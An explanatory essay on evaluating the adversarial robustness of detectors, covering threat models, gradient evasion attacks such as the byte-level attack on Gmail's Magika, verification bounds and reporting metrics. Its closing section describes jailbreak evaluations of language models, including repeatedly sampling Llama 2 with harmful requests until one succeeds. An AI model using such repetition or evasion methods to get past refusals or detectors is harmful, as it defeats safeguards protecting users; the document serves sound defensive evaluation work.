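# Measuring the adversarial robustness of deep learning detectors, and what would justify trusting one

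## What robustness means and why it is hard to measure

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone designs inputs to make it fail. It matters especially for detectors, which are models that label an input as malicious or benign. Organisations run detectors over email attachments, network traffic, web pages and the requests people type into language models, and in each setting someone gains when the detector errs. Ordinary accuracy tests use inputs that nobody has altered to fool the model, so they give little idea of how a detector will perform against someone trying to fool it.

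### Scores, thresholds and evasion

The attachment detector, an invented example, is a deep learning model that screens email attachments for malware. Software turns each file into a list of numbers, called its features (for a PDF, perhaps how often each keyword of the format occurs). The model computes a score from these features, and the detector flags the file if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. If it flags 950 of 1,000 malicious attachments and 50 of 10,000 benign ones, its true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 0.5%. As the threshold rises, both rates fall or stay the same, so neither means much without the other.

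In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters a malicious input so that the model labels it benign. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training data.

Much of the later work goes back to two papers from 2013. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) attacked detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.5% of benign files, and they let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, because removing keywords tends to corrupt a PDF. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small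 for people to notice could make a deep network misclassify an image, and they coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images.

The term "adversarial example" has since widened. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) apply it to any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an original input. This sense is more useful for malware, because an attacker does not care whether the altered file looks like the original as long as the malicious code still runs.

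### Gradients and distances

An attacker who has the model's details can use its gradient to work out what to change. The gradient at a given input lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score rises as that feature rises and the others stay fixed. To lower the score, the attacker can lower features with large positive entries, raise those with large negative entries, and largely ignore those with entries near zero. Backpropagation, which developers use to train neural networks, produces these entries with little computation.

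A robustness claim also needs a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, because no detector can be expected to withstand unlimited changes. This limit is called the perturbation budget, often written ε (epsilon), and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of features changed, regardless of how much each one changes. For example, adding 0.1 to one feature and subtracting 0.1 from each of two others is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity, about 0.17 in L2 and 3 in L0.

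None of these norms fits every task. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, suggest that L0 may suit yes-or-no features better than L-infinity. They add that in malware detection the size of the change may not matter, since the altered program only has to keep its malicious behaviour. They still defend the norms as a starting point, because an experiment can refute a claim stated in terms of a norm. The choice of a realistic measure and budget belongs in the threat model, which is the statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities.

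### Two definitions, and why sampling fails

Carlini and colleagues give two standard definitions of robustness. Write x for an input, y for its true label, f for the model and x′ for an altered input. Let D be the measure of distance and L the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's output. The expected worst-case loss is

average over (x, y) of [ the largest L(f(x′), y) among all x′ within distance ε of x ]

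If L is simply 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, this is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget causes an error. The other definition has no budget. It is the average smallest change that causes an error:

average over (x, y) of [ the smallest D(x, x′) among all x′ that the model misclassifies ]

A robust model has a low worst-case loss, and the smallest change that causes an error is large. The two quantities are closely related. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that if a method can determine whether any change within a given budget causes an error, it can also find the smallest such change by trying larger and smaller budgets.

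Each formula averages, over attachments, an extreme value taken over alterations of each attachment. A random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand attachments is enough to estimate the average fairly well, because the files outside the sample are mostly like those inside it and no single file changes the error rate much. The extreme value is harder to estimate because it can depend on a single alteration. A tester can try ten thousand alterations of one file, see the detector flag them all, and still have missed one that evades it.

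Carlini and colleagues quantify the difficulty by comparing a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so the two systems will almost certainly look the same. A tester would need about 693 million trials for an even chance of finding it. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If following the gradient leads to the failing input, the attacker can cause the failure at will.

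Szegedy and colleagues found the same gap between the effects of random and deliberate changes in experiments on handwritten digits. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, deliberate changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the attacked classifiers' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. They describe adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds.

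### A case with an exact answer

If a detector is linear, the tester can calculate the worst-case attack exactly instead of searching for it. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, here (2, −1, 0.5), and is the same at every input. The attacker's best move is therefore to lower x₁, raise x₂ and lower x₃, each by the full 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. This is enough for a malicious input scoring 0.3 above the threshold to evade the detector, but one scoring 0.4 above provably cannot, because every feature is already lowering the score by as much as its limit permits.

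Both definitions can be calculated directly. The smallest L-infinity change that brings an input down to the threshold is its score's distance above the threshold divided by 3.5, which is about 0.086 for the weaker input and 0.114 for the stronger. The average is 0.1. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the weaker input can evade detection, so the expected worst-case loss, counting errors, is one half even though the average smallest change equals the whole budget. The choice of norm matters as much. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × √5.25, or about 0.23, and neither input can evade detection.

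Random testing does badly even on a problem this small. If a tester draws each of the three changes at random between −0.1 and 0.1, about one draw in 384 gets the weaker input past the detector, while the gradient gives a change that works in one step. The gap grows with the number of features, because random changes tend to cancel out while deliberate ones add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that in a linear model with n features whose weights have average size m, an L-infinity budget of ε can shift the score by εmn. The paper's test case, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, had a 1.6% error rate. This rose to 99% under the exact worst-case change with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

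This short calculation does not work for deep networks. Many are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as every unit stays on the same side of zero, the network behaves like a linear model and the sum of weights gives the answer. But a change within the budget may switch some units on and others off, and each pattern of on and off units amounts to a linear model with different weights. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as the networks grow. Its test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 units each and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a 91-digit number.

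Verification is usually easier than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of those networks because their solver could ignore or discard many of the units. Tjeng and colleagues found that a large fraction of units could not switch within the small region of allowed changes, and went on to verify properties of networks with over 100,000 units. How much this helps depends on the network and on the budget, because a larger budget leaves more units free to switch.

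### Closing in from above and below

When a tester can't calculate the exact value, they can still find upper and lower bounds on it. A successful attack on an input shows that the model is not robust there, while a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change alters the label, shows that it is. For example, the attachment detector flags 950 of 1,000 unmodified malicious attachments. If an attack within the budget gets 300 of those 950 past it, the true positive rate under the worst allowed attack is at most 65%. If the tester can also prove that 200 of the others are safe, the rate is at least 20%. The remaining 450 are unresolved, so the true rate is somewhere from 20% to 65%. The smallest change that evades the detector can be bounded in the same way. An evasion at distance 0.08 shows that the smallest change is no larger than 0.08, and a proof that covers every change up to 0.03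 shows that it is no smaller than 0.03.

Evaluations usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the detector still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack inflates it.

A failed attack proves neither bound. In the early PDF experiments, for example, Biggio and colleagues ran the same gradient attack on neural networks as on the linear detectors, and the networks seemed much more robust. They attributed this to the network's score being nearly flat far from the threshold, which left the gradient close to zero, so the attack stalled after a few steps or never started. When they added a term that pulled the altered files towards the features of known benign ones, the attack again had a direction to follow and evaded the same networks far more often.

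A failed proof deserves equal suspicion, because the verifier may be too weak to prove robustness that the network has. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied several verification methods to one image classifier with about 65,000 units, under an L2 budget. Three leading methods certified 2.5%, 5.0% and 6.0% of the test images. A crude calculation that multiplies together one sensitivity figure per layer certified 47.5%, and the paper's own method certified 63.5%. Someone who saw only the 2.5% result might have rejected the network because of a limitation in the verifier's mathematics.

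Sometimes the bounds meet. For one classifier of handwritten digits and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest, giving the first exact figure of its kind on that dataset. Usually a gap remains, partly because attacks are too weak. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports upper bounds "markedly tighter" than those from projected gradient descent, the standard gradient attack, on two small-image datasets. The standard attack was therefore stopping well short of the worst case, even on benchmarks that researchers have studied for years.

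Readers also cannot assume that published tests used the best attack available. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that methods for comparing attacks have lagged behind the attacks, and that a robustness guarantee based on a flawed test may be invalid. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the field's progress, similarly argues that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. It describes robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved".

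## Stating who the attacker is and what they can do

Suppose a vendor claims only that the attachment detector is "robust to attack". If the claim covers every attack, it is false, since someone who broke into the mail server could rewrite the model. If it covers only some unspecified attacks, no experiment can disprove it, because the vendor can say that any successful attack was not the kind they meant. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defence. They write that without one, a claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

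A stated limit on the perturbation, such as an L2 norm of at most 1.5, makes the claim testable, and an attack must stay within that limit to refute it. An adversarial example whose perturbation has a tiny L-infinity norm but an L2 norm above 1.5 may be a good reason not to use the defence, but it does not refute the claim.

An evaluator can first specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, then the three points that Gilmer and colleagues add: where the attacker starts, who moves first and whether the game repeats.

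### The goal

An attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label is enough. Attacks on a detector with only two labels differ instead in which error the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues note that the defenders of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. But an attacker could also defeat the attachment detector by setting off so many false alarms that the office turns it off, and a test that altered only malicious files would miss that attack.

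An evaluation should also state what the attacker wants from the whole system, since achieving it may not require fooling the model under test. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on Gmail. Gmail first checks an attachment against the signatures of known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file's type, so that Gmail can send it to a scanner specialised for that type. The researchers changed bytes in malicious files so that Magika mistook their type and the files went to the wrong scanner. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the researchers confirmed that files altered this way could get through the entire pipeline. A robustness test of the right scanner alone would have missed this attack, because the attacker never had to fool that scanner.

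### Knowledge and secrets

Researchers usually describe what the attacker knows as white-box or black-box, but they use these terms inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared the definitions in published papers. The white-box attacker knew the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper used "gray-box" for almost the same attacker as the second paper's white-box one. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these labels and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component of the system. For example, an attacker who has the attachment detector's weights but not the software that turns files into features has only limited knowledge of the system.

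Carlini and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and which cryptographers follow when they publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. The defender of a model may also keep something secret, provided that it is easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

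By this standard, the attachment detector's weights are a poor secret, because replacing them means retraining the model and the attacker learns a little about them from each verdict they see. Google had publicly released Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same weights when Nasr and colleagues attacked the model, so the white-box assumption was true.

The test of the defences used a different threat model, in which the defender keeps a small set of secrets. A well-resourced attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Gmail now uses the defended model. Because the attacker's knowledge changed along with the model, the difference between the two success rates does not measure the model's improvement alone.

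A detector that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold, so the white-box test is the safer default. Apruzzese and colleagues still think defences against less informed attackers are worth developing, because those are the attackers a deployed system is likely to face. I see no real conflict between these positions, provided the developer of such a defence states which attacker it is for.

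### What the attacker may submit

No detector can withstand an attacker with unlimited abilities, who could tamper with the weights or plant a flaw during training. A threat model for evasion usually rules out such abilities and states which inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases, based on which inputs are allowed.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Security example |
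|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no human can detect | Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling one and found none |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a human | Someone on a blocklist wears a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
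| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required content or payload | A spammer delivers an advertisement, or a malware author delivers working code |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate's viewers will happily put up with cropped edges or an added border, so the changes can be obvious.

The missing example in the top row matters because most research on defences had assumed something close to that case. Attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, for instance because an unnoticed attack stays usable for longer, but they can make a detectable change if they can't find an undetectable one. Papers often cited the danger of subtly altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of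 machine learning.

### Starting point, order and repetition

In the standard research set-up, the attacker receives a random input from the test data and must alter it. A spammer who must get one particular message through a filter is in roughly this position. A spammer who only needs to get any advertisement through has much more freedom and may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. The attachment detector misses 50 of 1,000 unmodified malicious files, so an attacker who can choose among those files already has 50 that work. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made models less sensitive to small perturbations but raised their error rate on unmodified inputs, which makes this attack easier.

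The order of moves matters because, if the attacker has already settled on a method, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model to recognise them. If the defender moves first, the model has to cope with methods that nobody has thought of yet. Several papers that proposed ways of detecting adversarial examples left the order unclear, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later broke many of the proposals with attacks designed to defeat them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented some of this. A method that fails against a new attack may still be useful for catching attacks already in use.

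In practice, spam and malware defenders repeatedly retrain on what got through, and attackers adjust. Repeated attempts can also reveal an attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacking deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to the software and the models. Even so, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the paper recommends that a system stop answering after several bad inputs. This helps less against an attacker with a private copy of the model, who can practise on it without the defender knowing.

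### Does a small-perturbation test say anything about security?

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that appeared to use the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may add a perturbation whose norm is at most ε. They called these "toy games" and could not connect them to any specific security concern. To show how little a good result might mean, they tested the strongest defence at the time for handwritten digits, which its developers had trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When the attacker could change the background pixels freely but had to leave the digit intact, the model's robustness fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, needed a median of six queries to find an error.

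Carlini and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that the small-perturbation threat model is highly limited and that passing such a test does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend the threat model by arguing that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic threat models as well. The two groups, which both include Ian Goodfellow, agree that passing the test does not establish security. It remains open how much failing the test shows about a model's security against realistic attacks.

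For images, Carlini and colleagues' argument is almost purely logical. An attacker who may make any change that preserves a picture's content may also make a tiny one, so a model that fails on tiny changes also fails against this less restricted attacker.

Malware is a harder case because the tester may change features to values that no file can produce. Suppose one feature of the attachment detector counts a PDF keyword. An L-infinity test might lower the count from 3 to 2.9, but no PDF contains 2.9 copies of a keyword, and lowering the count to 2 may corrupt the file. Even if the detector fails the L-infinity test badly, it may not fail the realistic one, because it could still catch every working file that an attacker could build.

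A pass is no more informative. Malware authors already encrypt the malicious part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, so two copies with the same behaviour can differ almost everywhere. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that such people would limit themselves to a few changes in the defender's feature list. I think their criticism holds for a malware detector's features, and that the reply doesn't answer it.

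Testing a detector with small changes can expose weaknesses if the tester alters the files themselves, but attackers won't necessarily keep their changes small. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues agree that the usual reasons for limiting changes do not apply to malware, since altering 1,000 bytes inside a web page's hidden comment is no more visible than altering 10. They still count the bytes because this gives a rough measure of how hard the attack is and lets them compare defences. Their 13-byte result is evidence against Magika's robustness because they altered actual malware files.

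### What real attackers do

A threat model can be precise and still match no real attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group of academics and industry practitioners, looked for evidence of what attackers actually do and presented three case studies.

One paper describes Facebook's four-layer defence against spam. The system checks whether a script is performing the action, whether the account obtained its access legitimately, whether it behaves like a normal user, and only then whether the content itself breaks the rules. The deep learning classifiers that researchers often attack are used mostly in that last layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, so a threat model that lets the attacker query the content classifier and see its output assumes access that a Facebook spammer would not have.

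In another case study, researchers looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages. In July 2022 a security company's detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the most frequently targeted sites and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. Attackers had restyled the imitated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. These simple tricks don't require a gradient, although the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule one out for any given page. If a gradient attack had made the detector confidently classify a page as benign, that page would not have been marked uncertain, so the study is better evidence about common attacks than about the most successful ones.

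The remaining case was a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, but their query counts alone were a poor guide to how much time and expertise the attacks took. The winners, two experts, made 320 queries and their last submission came on day 42, after they had waited to see how others did. A single person in third place finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries but had largely automated its work.

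Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 relevant papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% experimented on a real machine learning system, and 27% never mentioned cost.

They propose instead that the designer first judge how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with the resources it would take, including time and expertise. The designer then simulates the attack to estimate the damage. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, and the designer adds a countermeasure only if the risk justifies its cost. Few attackers will spend weeks on a gradient-based attack if an afternoon's work produces a freshly packed file that gets past the attachment detector. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, made the same point when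 he asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples while so many more common attacks already evade detection. Evtimov and colleagues similarly say defenders should aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models.

This approach is weakest in its estimate of likelihood, because attacks can quickly become easier. Nasr and colleagues answered the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients with a case where using gradients was the easier route. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious, whereas fooling Magika took a published attack method and a public model. The result is evidence that the attack was practical against a production system in 2025, but they do not report any criminal having used it, and the result does not show how common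 it is.

One survey gives some idea of how common such attacks had been. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and 17.3% said yes. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning itself: three evasions and two poisonings. Two of the evasions were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. In the third, people spammed a job-search system.

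In a follow-up survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could access. Outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires, in 4.1% of cases. They could access the inputs, with or without the model, in 34.6%. The systems tended to allow either very few queries or unlimited ones, while research concentrated on the range in between. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers are often too generous in what they assume an attacker can do.

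These percentages are averages over many industries and count only the access that practitioners know about. An email detector such as Magika, which would have belonged to the 4.1%, has to accept files from strangers, so the fact that outsiders can't reach some other systems doesn't make it any safer.

More recent work has not replaced these figures. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes a gap between research on isolated models and practice with whole systems. It adds that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most attack research concerns evasion. The online survey in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) had 12 respondents, too few to estimate how common anything is. Poor reporting may also hide attacks. According to *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), organisations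 had no guidance on how to describe an AI security incident. The scheme it proposed has since become the basis for a reporting standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Until such reports accumulate, a shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

### A threat model for the attachment detector

The evidence supports a threat model that is strict about knowledge, since weights can leak or be public already, and generous about the changes an attacker can make to a file. For the attachment detector it might read:

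- Goal: get a malicious attachment labelled benign. Causing false alarms does not count.
- Knowledge: perfect knowledge of the feature software, the weights, the threshold and any defence.
- Abilities: change the file in any way, provided that it still opens and its malicious code still runs. The attacker cannot touch the training data, the model or the mail server.
- Starting point: a working malicious file, drawn at random from the test set, that the detector flags before any changes.
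- Order: the defender fixes the detector, and then the attacker designs the attack.
- Repetition: one round. The attacker can practise without limit on a private copy, and the defender does not retrain.

The assumption about the attacker's starting point is the most debatable, since a malware author could write a new program with the detector in mind. Nasr and colleagues make a similar assumption, arguing that writing malware and constructing adversarial examples take different expertise, so an attacker is likely to write the malware first and then turn it into an adversarial example.

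This threat model calls for a white-box attack using the 950 malicious files that the detector flags. The tester has to alter the actual files, run each one that evades the detector to confirm that it still works, and count those that do.

If the attacker could start from any malicious file they like, that count would no longer be the right measure. The attacker could use any of the 50 files the detector already misses, unaltered, and someone who needs only one working file does not care about the average over the other 950. The tester would have to measure how much effort it takes to find or write one file that gets through.

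If the knowledge line read "can submit attachments and see whether they arrive", the tester could no longer use gradients. They would have to search by trial and error or build a substitute model and attack that, and record how many submissions each success took. If the abilities line instead allowed a change of at most 0.1 to each feature, the tester could change the feature values directly without editing files. For a linear detector the answer would be exact, but it would cover many combinations of feature values that no attachment could produce.

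If the attacker moved first, the tester would collect files made by the attacker's existing method, retrain the detector on some of them and test it on the rest. If the attacker and defender both adapted every week, a single success rate would not be enough, and the tester would have to follow the detector through several rounds of attack and retraining, recording how many malicious files reached users' inboxes before each update.

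## Choosing the numbers to report

Testing the attachment detector this way produces results for hundreds of files and many alterations of each, and the tester has to condense these results into a few figures. Two accurate summaries of the same results can rank two detectors in opposite orders.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at a budget | What share of inputs does the detector still label correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget? |
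| Smallest successful change | How far must an attacker alter a typical input? |
| Attack success rate | For what share of a stated set of inputs does the attack reach its goal? |
| True positive rate under attack, at a fixed false positive rate | What share of malicious inputs does the detector still catch, at a rate of false alarms its users accept? |
| Success as a function of effort | How many attempts or steps does the attacker need? |

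### One budget or a whole curve

Suppose half the malicious files need a change of at least 0.05 to evade detector A and the other half need 0.30, while every file needs 0.12 to evade detector B. If an attacker can change a file by up to 0.10, A loses half its detections and B loses none. At a limit of 0.20, A still loses half, but B loses all of them. The average smallest change that evades detection is 0.175 for A and 0.12 for B, so A scores higher on this measure even though B is the better choice against an attacker limited to 0.10.

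Plotting robust accuracy against the budget avoids relying on a single budget. This takes little extra work if the attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, because the tester can sort the files by the size of that change and count how many fall below each budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, drew such curves for 16 image classifiers and found that the ranking of two defences against the same attack could change with the budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* notes that results in papers proposing attacks are also hard to compare, because some report success at a fixed budget and others report the median size of the change.

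The threat model for the attachment detector doesn't limit the size of a change, so plotting accuracy against the attacker's effort is more useful. Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries an attack used. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, their worst-case accuracy is the same, but the attacker has to work harder against the second. The tester could report the share of files that evade the attachment detector within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and say whether those attempts were on a private copy or the live system, where each query may be harder for the attacker.

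### What the attack success rate is a share of

In the earlier example, an attack gets 300 of the attachment detector's 950 detected files past it. The attack success rate could be 300 out of 950, counting only the detected files, or 300 out of 1,000, counting all the malicious files. A tester who submits all 1,000 files and counts every benign verdict would get 350 out of 1,000, because the count includes the 50 files that the detector missed without the attack. These figures are fairly close because the detector misses few unaltered files. The table compares this detector with a much weaker one.

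| | Flags 950 of 1,000, then loses 300 | Flags 400 of 1,000, then loses 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasions as a share of files detected before the attack | 31.6% | 10% |
| Evasions as a share of all malicious files | 30% | 4% |
| All malicious files labelled benign after the attack | 35% | 64% |
| True positive rate under attack | 65% | 36% |

The weaker detector looks much better in the first two rows, although it lets nearly twice as many malicious files through. Its attack success rate is low partly because it detected so few malicious files before the attack.

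Published work uses several of these denominators. Dong and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified inputs when any wrong label counts as a success, but by the number of all inputs when the attacker needs a particular label. For language models, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of harmful responses under attack by the number of responses evaluated. This rate includes requests that would have produced a harmful response without an attack, so the benchmark also reports the rate for unaltered requests.

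A detector that resists attack well can still miss most malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compared nine versions of a detector that its operators retrain as malware changes. One attack, which rewrote programs while preserving their behaviour, succeeded 12.9% of the time against the undefended version and 3.2% against the most resistant one. But the resistant version flagged only 31.3% of unaltered malware, compared with 70.3% for the undefended one. Multiplying each version's detection rate by the share of attacks that failed suggests that the resistant version would catch about 30% of malware under this attack and the undefended version about 61%.

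Those products are rough, because Li and colleagues measured attack success only on files that all nine versions detected. This made the comparison fair. Otherwise each version would have been tested on different files, and a version that detected only the most obvious malware would have had the easiest set. The undefended version's other detections were probably less confident and easier to evade. Even so, the attack would have to succeed on about 57% of all the files that version detects to bring it down to the resistant version's level. Readers can see the problem only because the study also reports detection rates on all the unaltered malware.

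### Holding the false positive rate fixed

A detector that flags every file has an attack success rate of zero and a true positive rate of 100% under any attack. To avoid rewarding such a detector, testers compare detectors at the same false positive rate. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the true and false positive rates must come from the same detector, threshold and test set.

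The choice of false positive rate can change the result a lot. Li and colleagues attacked one of their defended versions with small changes to its features. On average, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when they set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. Accepting more false alarms means lowering the threshold, so the attacker has to bring the score down further.

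The tester should choose the threshold using benign files that are not in the test set. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on protecting industrial control systems, warns that if researchers choose it after seeing the test data, the reported rates may reflect the design of the test more than the quality of the detector. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors, found that even a threshold set on separate benign files need not produce a stable number of false alarms. A report should therefore give both the intended false positive rate and the rate measured on the test set.

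### How many alarms are right

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a small computer network. If p is the share of inputs that are malicious (the base rate), TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

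His imagined network produced a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right.

Suppose an improved attachment detector still catches 95% of malicious files but has a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%. If it screens a million attachments a day and 100 of them are malicious, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 8.7% of its alarms will be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

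If evasion cuts the true positive rate to 40%, the detector raises 40 correct alarms a day and still about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 3.8%. The total falls by only 5%, from about 1,095 to 1,040, so the people handling the alarms might not notice. But the number of malicious files reaching users rises from 5 a day to 60. Someone who looked only at the delivered attachments might not notice either, since more than 99.99% of them would still be benign.

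Overall accuracy is even less useful here. The improved detector labels about 99.9% of attachments correctly when nobody is trying to evade it, but a program that never raised an alarm would label 99.99% correctly.

The mix of files in a test set can hide the problem. With 1,000 malicious files and 10,000 benign ones, the same detector would raise 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. The true and false positive rates don't depend on the mix, because each is calculated from only one kind of file. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes this point about detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model reads. A tester can therefore measure both rates on a convenient mix of files and put them into Axelsson's formula with the base rate expected in use.

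The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after it. Axelsson was concerned that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. He had no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. An email system that automatically quarantines flagged files doesn't depend on an operator's trust in the same way, but it would delay about 1,000 legitimate attachments a day.

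### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and a 99.3% chance within 500.

Comparing attacks that had different numbers of attempts can be very misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier paper on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. That paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But its method generated 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. With a 1% chance of success per response, 392 responses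 would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

They also submitted harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, to Llama 2, a language model from 2023, with its settings adjusted to make the responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Most of the jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored below 60% on that model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different software to judge success, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack clearly ought to beat simple repetition.

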